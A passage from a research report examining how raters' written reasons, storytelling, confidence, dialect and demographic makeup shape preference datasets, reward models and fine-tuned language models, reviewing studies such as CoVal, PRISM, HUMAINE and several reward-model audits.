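Raters can also introduce a bias just by choosing between answers, without giving reasons, if they tend to prefer a certain style of reasoning. Suppose a user writes that they told their last employer about their epilepsy and were out of work within a month. One answer treats this as important information about the risk of disclosure. Another calls it "anecdotal" and lists five general advantages of openness. If raters usually pick the list, fine-tuning will make such lists more common. Users then lose out,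 and most of them have never rated anything.

Developers could make the same mistake on purpose, by choosing a narrow ideal of good speech. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue that the norms for a conversational model should depend on the setting, and they treat scientific conversation, democratic debate and creative exchange separately. They focus on written English and leave open how their account would apply to other languages or to oral traditions. A developer who applied the norms of scientific conversation to every topic would have trouble with the user who lost a job. One person's experience is weak evidence in a scientific paper but may be very good evidence about what to do next.

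Kay and colleagues describe how models can pick up prejudices in pre-training and fine-tuning and repeat them to a great many people while seeming objective. Readers may then believe the model over people with first-hand experience. They would be giving those people too little credibility, as hearers do in Fricker's cases, and also giving the model too much.

A model has good reason to tell fewer first-person stories than people do, because it has never had a job. If it wrote "when I told my employer", it would be making that up, and raters would be right to mark it down. Counting first-person stories in a model's answers is therefore a poor way to look for bias. A more useful test would compare how raters treat two honest answers to the epilepsy question, one that gives only the law and one that also reports what people with epilepsy say happened after they told an employer.

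## Which written reasons and styles of speech survive into training

The usual training formulas can't take a written reason as input, so a developer who wants to use one has to convert it into another form. OpenAI has tried two ways of doing this with the same group of raters. It looked for general rules behind their explanations, and it had them write and score criteria for a good answer.

### From explanations to proposed rules

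OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people surveyed in 19 countries with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. About a third of them lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, Kenya, India and Japan. They could explain their choices in their native language, but they all had to be able to read English, so someone who reads only Swahili couldn't take part.

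Each rater saw 5 to 20 invented requests that people might reasonably want handled differently. Every request came with four answers, three of them generated to reflect different opinions about the best response. The raters ranked the answers and explained their rankings.

To find out where the public and the Model Spec disagreed, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how one model interprets the Spec, which leaves a lot open. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

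The company then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec:

- In the automated method, a model examined the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the answers again under the new wording, and a proposal passed if it brought the model's rankings closer to the raters'.
- In the "human-first" method, a researcher read through the responses and proposed changes. A model then checked whether the raters' explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it.

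In one conversation, the researcher inferred that raters would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI gives no other example, but says more generally that the automated method couldn't reliably match the researcher's reasoning. However, one person can't read the explanations from a much larger survey.

A story could easily have the same problem. Suppose a rater explains a ranking by writing, "My brother talked like this before he went into hospital." The sentence states no rule, so the reader has to infer that the user's message resembles what the brother said, and that the best answer was the one that took it seriously. A model checking explanations against a proposed rule about suicidal intent might count this one as support or as not addressing the rule.

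The automated method also disadvantages uncommon reasons, because a proposed rule has to improve agreement with the crowd's rankings. A rule that matters in only a few conversations can improve that agreement only slightly.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some and put off or rejected others. OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed the final proposals to the raters, and says that only going back to them would settle whether a rule matched what they meant.

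### From explanations to criteria

The same survey also asked people for criteria for judging answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoVal* how they turned these into a public dataset. After ranking the answers to a request, raters scored six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive score meant that an answer should do what the criterion described, a negative score meant that it should avoid it, and a score further from zero meant that the rater cared more. Raters could also write and score their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only one person's score.

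Language models then removed entries that weren't criteria, such as "+1" and "I like this", along with unclear or largely irrelevant ones. They also removed criteria that would be hard to apply because they contradicted themselves or were "excessively subjective". This left 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per request. About 17 people had rated each request. If they all saw the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of the 15 came from raters, which means that many raters had no criterion of their own in the final list.

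Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the result. The full list keeps every criterion that survived the cleaning, even when two of them conflict. Each criterion that an answer meets adds its average score multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who scored it. A criterion that 16 people score at an average of 5 adds 5 × 2 = 10, and so does a criterion scored 10 by only the person who wrote it (10 × 1). One person who cares strongly can therefore count as much as 16 people who care moderately, far more influence than a majority vote would allow.

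The core list has at most four criteria per request. A language model rewrites every criterion as something an answer should do, merges those that repeat each other, and selects the highest-scoring compatible ones. People review the results. About 95% of requests end up with four criteria. All criteria on the list count equally, so it no longer matters how strongly anyone felt about them.

### Thirteen criteria become four

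One of the published examples is the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The full list has 13 criteria and the core list has four. Hitzig and colleagues don't show which criteria went into which, so this table matches them by their wording:

| Core list | Probable sources in the full list |
|---|---|
| Cite evidence from real trials and academic studies | Four criteria that ask for data, past examples or statistics from other countries |
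| Give thorough pros and cons so that users can decide for themselves | Two criteria that ask for both sides, and one against taking a one-sided stance |
| Don't imply that poorer people are lazy | One criterion against hinting at this |
| Discuss effects on work, including payments that cover only subsistence | One criterion about work incentives, and one about a payment that prevents starvation but doesn't cover every bill |
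| (nothing) | Explain how the idea arose; avoid moral and policy points unrelated to the economy; stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming |

The core list merges four requests for evidence, which loses little. It also omits one person's exception for overwhelming evidence, which matters more. That person thought the model should sometimes take a side, but the core list requires pros and cons however strong the evidence is.

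A rater wanted the model to consider a payment that would stop people starving and still leave them a reason to work. In the core list, this criterion becomes a remark about how "subsistence-level" designs can "preserve incentives", which fairly summarizes the point about work but no longer mentions hunger.

The criterion about laziness reached the core list although it concerns respect, not evidence or balance. The person who wrote it may have been called lazy while out of work, or may just dislike rudeness. Either way, the process also keeps some criteria that wouldn't improve an argument.

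The other examples are also mixed. In one, a manager wants to avoid hiring women for leadership roles. The core list keeps a point about the business advantages of having women in leadership but drops the full list's suggestion to name successful women, such as the former Pepsi chief executive Indra Nooyi. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core list keeps a request for simple analogies and metaphors but drops one for Islamic context. A few examples picked for publication can't show whether the process generally favours one kind of reason.

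### What a story could become

Ruth, the imagined rater with epilepsy, could write at least three things in the box for new criteria:

- "I told them at the interview. They had been so friendly, and then I never heard back." This doesn't say what an answer should do, so the cleaning step would probably remove it.
- "Warn that some employers drop applicants who disclose an illness." This would probably pass, but it would hide the experience behind it.
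- "Report what people with epilepsy say happened after they told an employer." This might pass too, and would reward answers that include other people's testimony.

The format therefore leaves raters little room to give a story as a reason, but they can write criteria that ask for stories in the answers. To do this, Ruth has to realise that she needs to turn her experience into an instruction. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that raters differ in how well they can put what they want into words, which is close to Young's worry about discussions that reward certain ways of speaking. The six ready-made criteria may help people who find writing difficult, but they may also steer everyone towards what the researchers had already thought of.

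Ruth has a better place for her story in the same survey, where she explains her ranking. A researcher who read it there could recognise the point and propose a rule, but the criteria would still contain only the researcher's version of it.

Turning everyone's words into similar instructions also removes each person's way of explaining, which a model could otherwise learn. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets in which four people judged pairs of sentences and explained each judgement. One person wrote the longest explanations, and another used the first person most often. On one dataset, after the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences being judged, a classifier correctly identified the writer of a single explanation 57% of the time (25% would be chance). Given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was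 right 96% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also trained small models to imitate each person's judgements and explanations. They labelled the target person's explanation as preferred and another person's as rejected, even though both were valid. A developer could use this method to keep each rater's voice, although the experiment involved only a few people and the tasks gave them little reason to tell stories.

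### How well the lists predict people's choices

Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether people prefer the answers that score well on these lists. They recruited 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, and used 140 of the requests. Each person ranked three answers to a request. The first was the one the original raters had liked best. The second was the first after a model had rewritten it up to three times, working in another criterion each time. The third was the same model's rewrite of the first to be clearer and more helpful in general, done without seeing the criteria.

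When two answers had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The researchers then averaged all the raters' rankings for each request. The full list put 75% of pairs in the same order as this average ranking, and the core list put 76% in the same order.

The second result is higher mainly because averaging removes disagreement between individuals. Suppose that in every pair, 65% of raters prefer the same answer. A score that always ranked the majority's favourite higher would match the crowd ranking perfectly but predict only 65% of individual choices.

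The four core criteria did about as well as the full list of around 15, and the two lists put about 90% of pairs in the same order. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the core list keeps most of the signal. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the crowd, but losing a reason that matters to one rater in 17 would barely change the result of such a test. Without Ruth's criterion, the core list might predict the crowd just as well or even better.

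Agreement with the crowd was lower on the four answers from the original survey, at 61% for the full list and 58% for the core list, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. The researchers warn against comparing these results directly because the two sets of answers differed.

The CoVal researchers used the lists of criteria to score five GPT-5-family models and do not report training any model on them. They recommend CoVal mainly for auditing and research, and warn that a model trained to maximise the score might write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. So none of these written reasons is known to have affected a released model through CoVal.

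### When a model decides whom to believe

Language models did much of the sorting in both of OpenAI's projects. If developers also use them to judge whether a rater's report is credible, the models may treat some people's reports differently from others'.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guessing game. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to work out which urn the chips come from. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The model can't check the report, so it states how reliable it thinks the participant is, from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the report is as likely to be false as true, so the model learns nothing from it. The researchers varied only how they described the participant.

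The largest gap came from GPT-5.6-luna, a smaller OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort:

| Participant described as | Reports set aside (reliability of exactly 0.5) | Average reliability when the model made an assessment | Average over all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 46% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| White | 9% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The participants told the truth 80% of the time, however they were described. An audit of only the reports the model assessed would find a slight preference for Black participants. It would miss the much larger number of reports the model discarded, often while stating that it was not considering race.

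Among other models, Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and a larger OpenAI model set aside white participants' reports more often. When luna set reports aside, it often mentioned race when the wording was "Black" in English, but never when it was "negro", the ordinary Spanish translation.

Two obvious remedies made things worse. When the researchers warned luna, this time run at low effort, that reports weren't always accurate, the share of reports it set aside rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it set aside most reports from every group. They succeeded when they scored the model's trust over 12 rounds and showed it after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of the five model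 configurations tested.

Arnold and colleagues connect their result to Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, though in their case the loss of credibility comes from an attempt to prevent prejudice. But their models judged reports about coloured chips, and nobody has shown that models discard raters' explanations in the same way. OpenAI's models checked whether a comment was usable or supported a rule, not whether its author was honest.

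The remedy that worked would also be hard to apply to raters' reasons. Researchers can reveal a chip's colour, but nobody can show a model how important Ruth's experience truly is. Deleting all personal descriptions from comments wouldn't help either, because "I have epilepsy" is part of what makes Ruth's comment worth reading.

### The styles that raters reward

Raters' choices alone can also influence a model's style. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in these choices across seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and a language model described each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, adjusting for answer length.

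Several of the features concern personal experience or something close to it:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | General advice or instructions, not personal anecdotes | +7 |
| PRISM | Impersonal practical advice, not anecdotes or digressions | −6 |
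| Anthropic's early dialogue data | Guidance, resources or questions instead of personal opinions or experiences | −3 |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 |

These results don't show a general penalty for anecdotes. The two Reddit results seem to conflict, although the features are only rough descriptions and each compares anecdotes with a slightly different alternative. The PRISM and Anthropic results slightly favor personal material, but they mix anecdotes with opinions or digressions. Community Alignment shows the clearest preference for practical advice, but the alternative there is reflection, not testimony.

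Reddit also differs from the other datasets in the table because people wrote its answers and its "ratings" are other users' upvotes. Models wrote the answers in the other three datasets, so raters there had good reason to distrust first-person anecdotes.

In Community Alignment, "narrative prose" lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, the largest penalty for anything called "narrative". The term there means paragraphs instead of a list, whether or not the answer tells a story. This penalty could hurt stories indirectly, because people normally tell them in paragraphs. A reward model trained on these choices might give a story a low score even if the raters had no objection to stories.

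Another result from Community Alignment shows how a model could learn the wrong reason for a choice. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters disliked the environment, since 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer began by explaining that sustainability should come first. The raters probably rejected such answers because they didn't address the question, but a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even for users who ask about it.

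A short written reason could correct this mistake. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method found in the same pairs. An AI judge decided that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four most relevant features, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the rest. The method didn't use the explanations, so this is good evidence that the features often capture what raters had in mind. The other 40% were too vague, mentioned something the method had missed, or gave a reason unrelated to any of these features.

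### Confidence

Raters may also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the raters. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68), though this doesn't show which caused the other. The researchers then checked 300 answers for errors themselves. Raters missed factual errors more often in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, though the researchers found fewer.

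The experiment used models that are now several generations old. One of them, Llama 2, had been trained on a large amount of human preference data, and its answers were more assertive than other models' answers of the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. The models differed in many other ways, though, so preference training may not be the cause.

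Raters don't always reward confidence, however. In Anthropic's early dialogue data, Movva and colleagues found that answers expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question were 14 points less likely to win. But in PRISM, where many conversations were about divisive subjects, answers that stated definite opinions were 8 points less likely to win. People may want a model to be confident about facts and more reserved about its opinions.

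This could matter for testimony. Ruth can be sure of what happened to her but not of why, so an accurate answer about her experience would have to include that doubt. Some raters might score the answer lower for it.

### Dialect

A reward model can also respond to the variety of English people use. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They translated the requests and answers in 1,843 existing comparisons into African American Language, using rules that its speakers had checked. If the models responded only to meaning, the translation would make no difference.

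All 17 reward models became worse at picking the answer people had preferred. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the request was in mainstream English, but it preferred an answer that supplied a number when the wording was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

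The reward models also gave answers lower scores when they were translated into African American Language. They scored replies in mainstream English higher even when the user's request was in African American Language. A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer every user in mainstream English.

The translations may account for part of this. Speakers of the dialect thought one of the two translation methods kept the meaning well, but rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models could have given lower scores for odd spelling as well as for dialect. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from social media. Six models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine gave significantly higher scores to the African American Language versions, and two showed no clear difference.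 These texts weren't answers to prompts, which are what reward models normally score. The evidence of bias is strong for machine-translated answers but uncertain for natural writing.

It's also unclear whether a model should reply in a user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used African American Language than when it used standard English. A user may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it. That preference would justify some of the steering towards mainstream English, but not the lower accuracy.

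Because the experiment covers only requests and answers, it doesn't show what happens when a rater writes an explanation in African American Language and a model decides whether it is clear enough to keep. CoVal's full list contains spelling mistakes and ungrammatical sentences, so its cleaning step at least didn't require polished English.

### The missing experiment

No study found for this report directly tests whether raters prefer an analytic answer to a narrative one when both say the same thing, or whether developers are more likely to keep a reason when its author presents it as an argument. Several studies test closely related questions.

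In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated how plausible an answer to an everyday question was on a five-point scale. Some also saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it or both, all written by GPT-4o. An argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by almost half a point, while an argument against lowered the rating of correct answers by more than a point. An argument in favour of a correct answer also lowered its rating, perhaps because people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. The experiment only tested arguments, so it can't show whether a story would have had more or less effect.

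*ARGUS* (2026) examines storytelling on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and finds that texts that create curiosity and suspense are more likely to persuade. But a persuasive comment in a debate isn't the same as a preferred answer from a chatbot. Raiyan's *Narrative over Numbers*, which appears in Discourse Depot's *Metaphor Audit* (2026), studies the identifiable victim effect (the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to statistics) in language models, not in raters.

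A direct test of answers would use pairs that give the same facts and the same recommendation. One answer to the epilepsy question could state the risks of disclosure as general points, and the other could convey them through a real person's account, clearly attributed. The two would need to match in length, layout and degree of confidence, since each can affect ratings by itself. A classifier like those in *ARGUS* could check that the answers differed in how much they told a story.

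The questions should include some for which experience is good evidence and some for which it isn't. Raters would be right to prefer analysis on a question about drug doses, but that preference would be harder to defend on a question about what it's like to disclose an illness. About 800 independent choices would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 55 to 45, although a real study would need more because each rater would judge several pairs.

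Testing written reasons would require a second experiment. Researchers could attach an argument, testimony, a longer story or nothing to the same rating, run the comments through a process like CoVal's, and count how often each point reached the full list and the core list. Following Arnold and colleagues, they could also vary only how the rater describes herself, to distinguish bias against stories from bias against the people who tell them.

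The last step would be to train otherwise identical reward models on the results and have them score new answers about disclosing an illness. If Ruth's point changed the scores when she argued it but not when she told it as a story, that would be direct evidence that the form of a reason affects what a model learns.

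## How ratings differ between groups, and whether the trained model differs too

A developer might get a different model by asking different people for ratings, even with the same form and instructions. This would happen only if groups of raters preferred different answers and training carried those differences into the model's behaviour. Researchers have studied differences in ratings far more than their effect on the trained model, because comparing ratings takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning a separate model for each group.

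### Who gets to pick the model

Few preference datasets record much about their raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues set out to link every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that supplies people for paid studies. Their British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they set quotas so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. The pool still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

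Nearly 1,400 of the recruits then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each recruit to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the recruit scored every answer.

Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by how often each one beat the others, then repeated the ranking with raters from one region at a time. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. These are large changes, but the regional rankings have no margins of error, and a region needed only 20 people to be included. The order also changed a lot, especially in the middle of the list, when they repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole dataset, so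 some of the regional differences are probably due to chance.

The topic of conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. This makes groups harder to compare, because they talk about different things. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. The researchers reduced the problem by ranking models only on data from people who had equal numbers of each type of conversation, but groups could still raise different subjects within a type.

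Their most useful test asks what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone else. It has four steps:

1. Draw a panel at random from the American sample.
2. Find the model with the highest average score from that panel.
3. Measure how well this model suits a wider population, either by its average score or by how often people rated it highest among the models they saw.
4. Repeat many times, with panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people who represent the whole sample, and with panels of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

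Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Panels drawn from a single group also tended to choose worse models for people outside that group. All-white panels of 100 seemed to do worse than representative panels of the same size for people who weren't white. They seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred them.

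No panel of raters could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample ranked first only 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

The panels chose among finished models rather than training new ones. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (2024), a longer first version of the paper, says that training models on different groups' ratings was beyond its scope. The 21 models differed in size, maker and pre-training, so switching between them could change far more than retraining one model on another group's ratings would.

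### Age and the HUMAINE rankings

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used a much larger pool of raters to compare groups. In the project, called HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each rater chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The rater then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four qualities and overall.

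The researchers recruited people from 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. A single person belongs to several groups, so a preference that looks political might come from age. To separate these influences, the researchers gave every model a general skill score and adjusted it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, estimating all the adjustments together. The adjustments are simply added, so this method could miss a preference specific to, say, young Black Republicans.

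Petrova and colleagues then measured how far a model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did best with older people.

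Ranks can exaggerate a small difference in taste. If 51% of young people prefer model A to model B and 49% of older people do, the two models swap places even though the groups' preferences are nearly the same. This could easily have happened in HUMAINE, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically. Chance is less likely to explain why age stands out. The 22 groups each supplied a similar number of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636, so noise should have affected the rankings by age about as much as the others.

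The age effect may still be partly due to what people discussed. HUMAINE's raters chose their own topics, and PRISM shows that older people ask about different topics than younger people and that a model's rank depends on the topic.

Older raters also declared ties more often, in 12.5% of their overall judgements compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. In judgements of how well the models performed the task, the share of ties rose with age from 32% to 39%. Some developers drop ties before training, which would discard a larger share of older people's judgements.

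All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and would benefit if AI companies decided that they needed more representative samples. Petrova and colleagues have released their data, so others can check the result. They didn't compare men with women, or people with different levels of education or income. Prolific also supplied the raters for PRISM and for the fine-tuning experiment below, so all three projects leave out people who would never sign up for paid online studies.

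### Fine-tuning on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether group differences survive training by training models on different groups' ratings and keeping everything else the same. They used 1,095 raters from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

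The researchers used only prompts related to gender, so that differences in subject matter wouldn't affect the comparison between raters. One prompt was a question about why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid". An old open model with no safety training generated the answers. The researchers sometimes gave it instructions, such as to reply as someone who believes in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

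Men were less likely than women to call an answer toxic or biased. Conservatives were more likely than liberals, and Black raters more likely than white raters, to call an answer sensitive or emotionally aware. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), so if half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. The table below converts the other odds ratios in the same way.

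The team then fine-tuned models on one group's ratings at a time, using direct preference optimization and the same number of ratings from each group being compared. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each answer from the fine-tuned models a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness.

| Groups compared | If half of the first group agreed, how many of the second would? | Gap between the trained models |
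|---|---|---|
| Women and men, on toxicity | 45% | Women's model 3.4 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives, on emotional awareness | 56% | Liberals' model 5.0 points more aware |
| White and Black raters, on emotional awareness | 59% | White raters' model 4.7 points more aware |

All three gaps were statistically significant. In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women objected more to toxicity, and liberals and white raters were less likely to call an answer emotionally aware. Stricter raters may reject more borderline answers, which would teach the model to avoid them.

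Ali and colleagues call the higher scores "improvements", which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is correct. Black raters might find the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware than the other model. The researchers could have tested this by asking Black and white raters to judge both models' answers. They checked the scorer against two experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. That is reasonable for a rough measure, but the errors are large compared with a gap of five points. They would matter a great deal if they were more common for one group's preferred style than for the other's.

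Another weakness is the small number of raters. Only 138 of the 1,095 were Black, so the comparison by ethnicity rests on at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group. Repeating the training on seven base models shows that the gap isn't specific to one model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. A different group of 138 Black raters might have produced a larger gap or none. A good check would be to train two models on two random samples of white raters and measure how much they differ, but Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

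The differences also appeared only in the quality each model was trained on, at least with datasets this small. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and models trained on the two groups' emotional awareness ratings didn't differ significantly in toxicity.

### What the 53% and the 22% refer to

In the same experiment, the way the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than who gave them. For these tests they used everyone's toxicity ratings and changed one step at a time. The figures below show how far each method lowered toxicity, on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before fine-tuning:

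| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating kept, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating kept, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One rating per answer, picked at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

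Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating was 53% more effective than majority voting and that a five-point scale was 22% more effective than a binary one. These percentages compare the reductions in toxicity (0.242 with 0.158, and 0.242 with 0.198), not the final models' toxicity. If the models had started at 0.5, for example, majority voting would have left them at 0.342 and keeping every rating at 0.258, which is about 25% lower.

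On the same scale, the gap between keeping every rating and using majority voting was 0.084, more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Changing the training algorithm made an even bigger difference. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization cut toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, cut it by only 0.020.

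The researchers conclude that disagreement between raters contains information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. Their results partly support this, but keeping every rating also gives the model more to learn from. Each answer had about three raters, and the other methods reduced their ratings to one or none. The "full consensus" method probably failed for lack of data, since it discarded the roughly 85% of answers that raters disagreed about.

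Averaging did much better than majority voting, probably because a vote among three people with five options often has no winner. If the raters choose 1, 2 and 5, each option has one vote and the researchers' rule picks one of them at random. Averaging gives 2.67, which rounds to 3 and reflects all three opinions. Majority voting did barely better than picking one rater at random, as one would expect if many of its winners were random too. The amount of data can't explain averaging's advantage, because both methods produce one rating per answer. So the experiment is good evidence against this kind of vote with very few raters, but it doesn't show that the lost information came from minority groups.

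The advantage of the five-point scale also calls for caution, because nobody filled in a two-point form. The team created the two-point version by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, which left it with less data. People who see only two options might answer differently.

All seven base models had been altered to remove their safety training. A commercial model that rarely writes anything toxic has less room to improve, so both the group gaps and the design effects might be smaller for such a model.

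### Whose views reward models match

Commercial developers don't usually release separate models for separate groups of raters, so outsiders have looked for group differences in finished reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models with multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned each model's scores for the answers to a question into percentages that add up to 100, then compared them with the share of people who chose each answer. The resulting alignment score is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

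Elle ran the same kind of comparison on PRISM. Alignment with all of PRISM's raters together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models, and it varied more between models than between demographic groups. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly. On the survey questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), less similar for ethnic groups (0.30) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). The groups that the models matched best included people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes under $30,000. The models matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

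This order may be weak evidence of whose opinions the reward models favour. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" the same score, so its percentages are 50 and 50. A group that splits evenly has an alignment of 1, a perfect match. A group that answers "yes" 80% of the time gets 0.7, although the model favours neither answer. People with firm political views probably give more lopsided answers than others, so they could match poorly with a reward model that scores the options almost equally.

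Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, for example by adding that the user was born female. This barely helped, and most models matched the groups better without it. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt instruction to make up for missing raters. Most of the data dates from 2024, and newer reward models may respond better to such instructions.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, by Li and colleagues, avoids the problem of lopsided answers because it uses only the order of the scores. The researchers took pairs of answers that PRISM raters had scored and checked whether each of nine reward models put them in the same order as the rater did. They calculated this agreement rate for every group and reported the distance between the highest and lowest groups:

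| Trait | Gap in agreement across the nine reward models (percentage points) | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

The large gaps between religious groups may partly reflect chance, because the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to grow when there are many groups and some are small. If a group supplied only 100 comparisons, its agreement rate could easily be five points off by chance. One reward model's 10.1-point gap between religious groups wasn't statistically significant. The significance test also treats every comparison as independent, although each rater supplied many of them, so it will sometimes give a significant result where there is no real difference. The results for ethnicity and location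 are more convincing because the gaps, though smaller, appeared so consistently.

Low agreement with a group can have causes other than bias. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so the ratings of a group that raised more contentious subjects would be harder to predict. Ratings would also be harder to predict in a group whose members disagreed more among themselves.

Neither audit can trace a gap to the people who rated the training data, since their traits are mostly unknown. A reward model also begins as a language model and may have picked up some of its leanings in pre-training. Li and colleagues offer one clue that the ratings matter. Two of their reward models had the same base model but different preference data, and their gaps clearly differed (14.9 versus 9.9 points for religion, and 8.1 versus 5.1 for location). But the two datasets may have differed in much more than their raters,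 so the experiment by Ali and colleagues is better evidence that changing the raters changes the model.

### How well traits stand in for judgements

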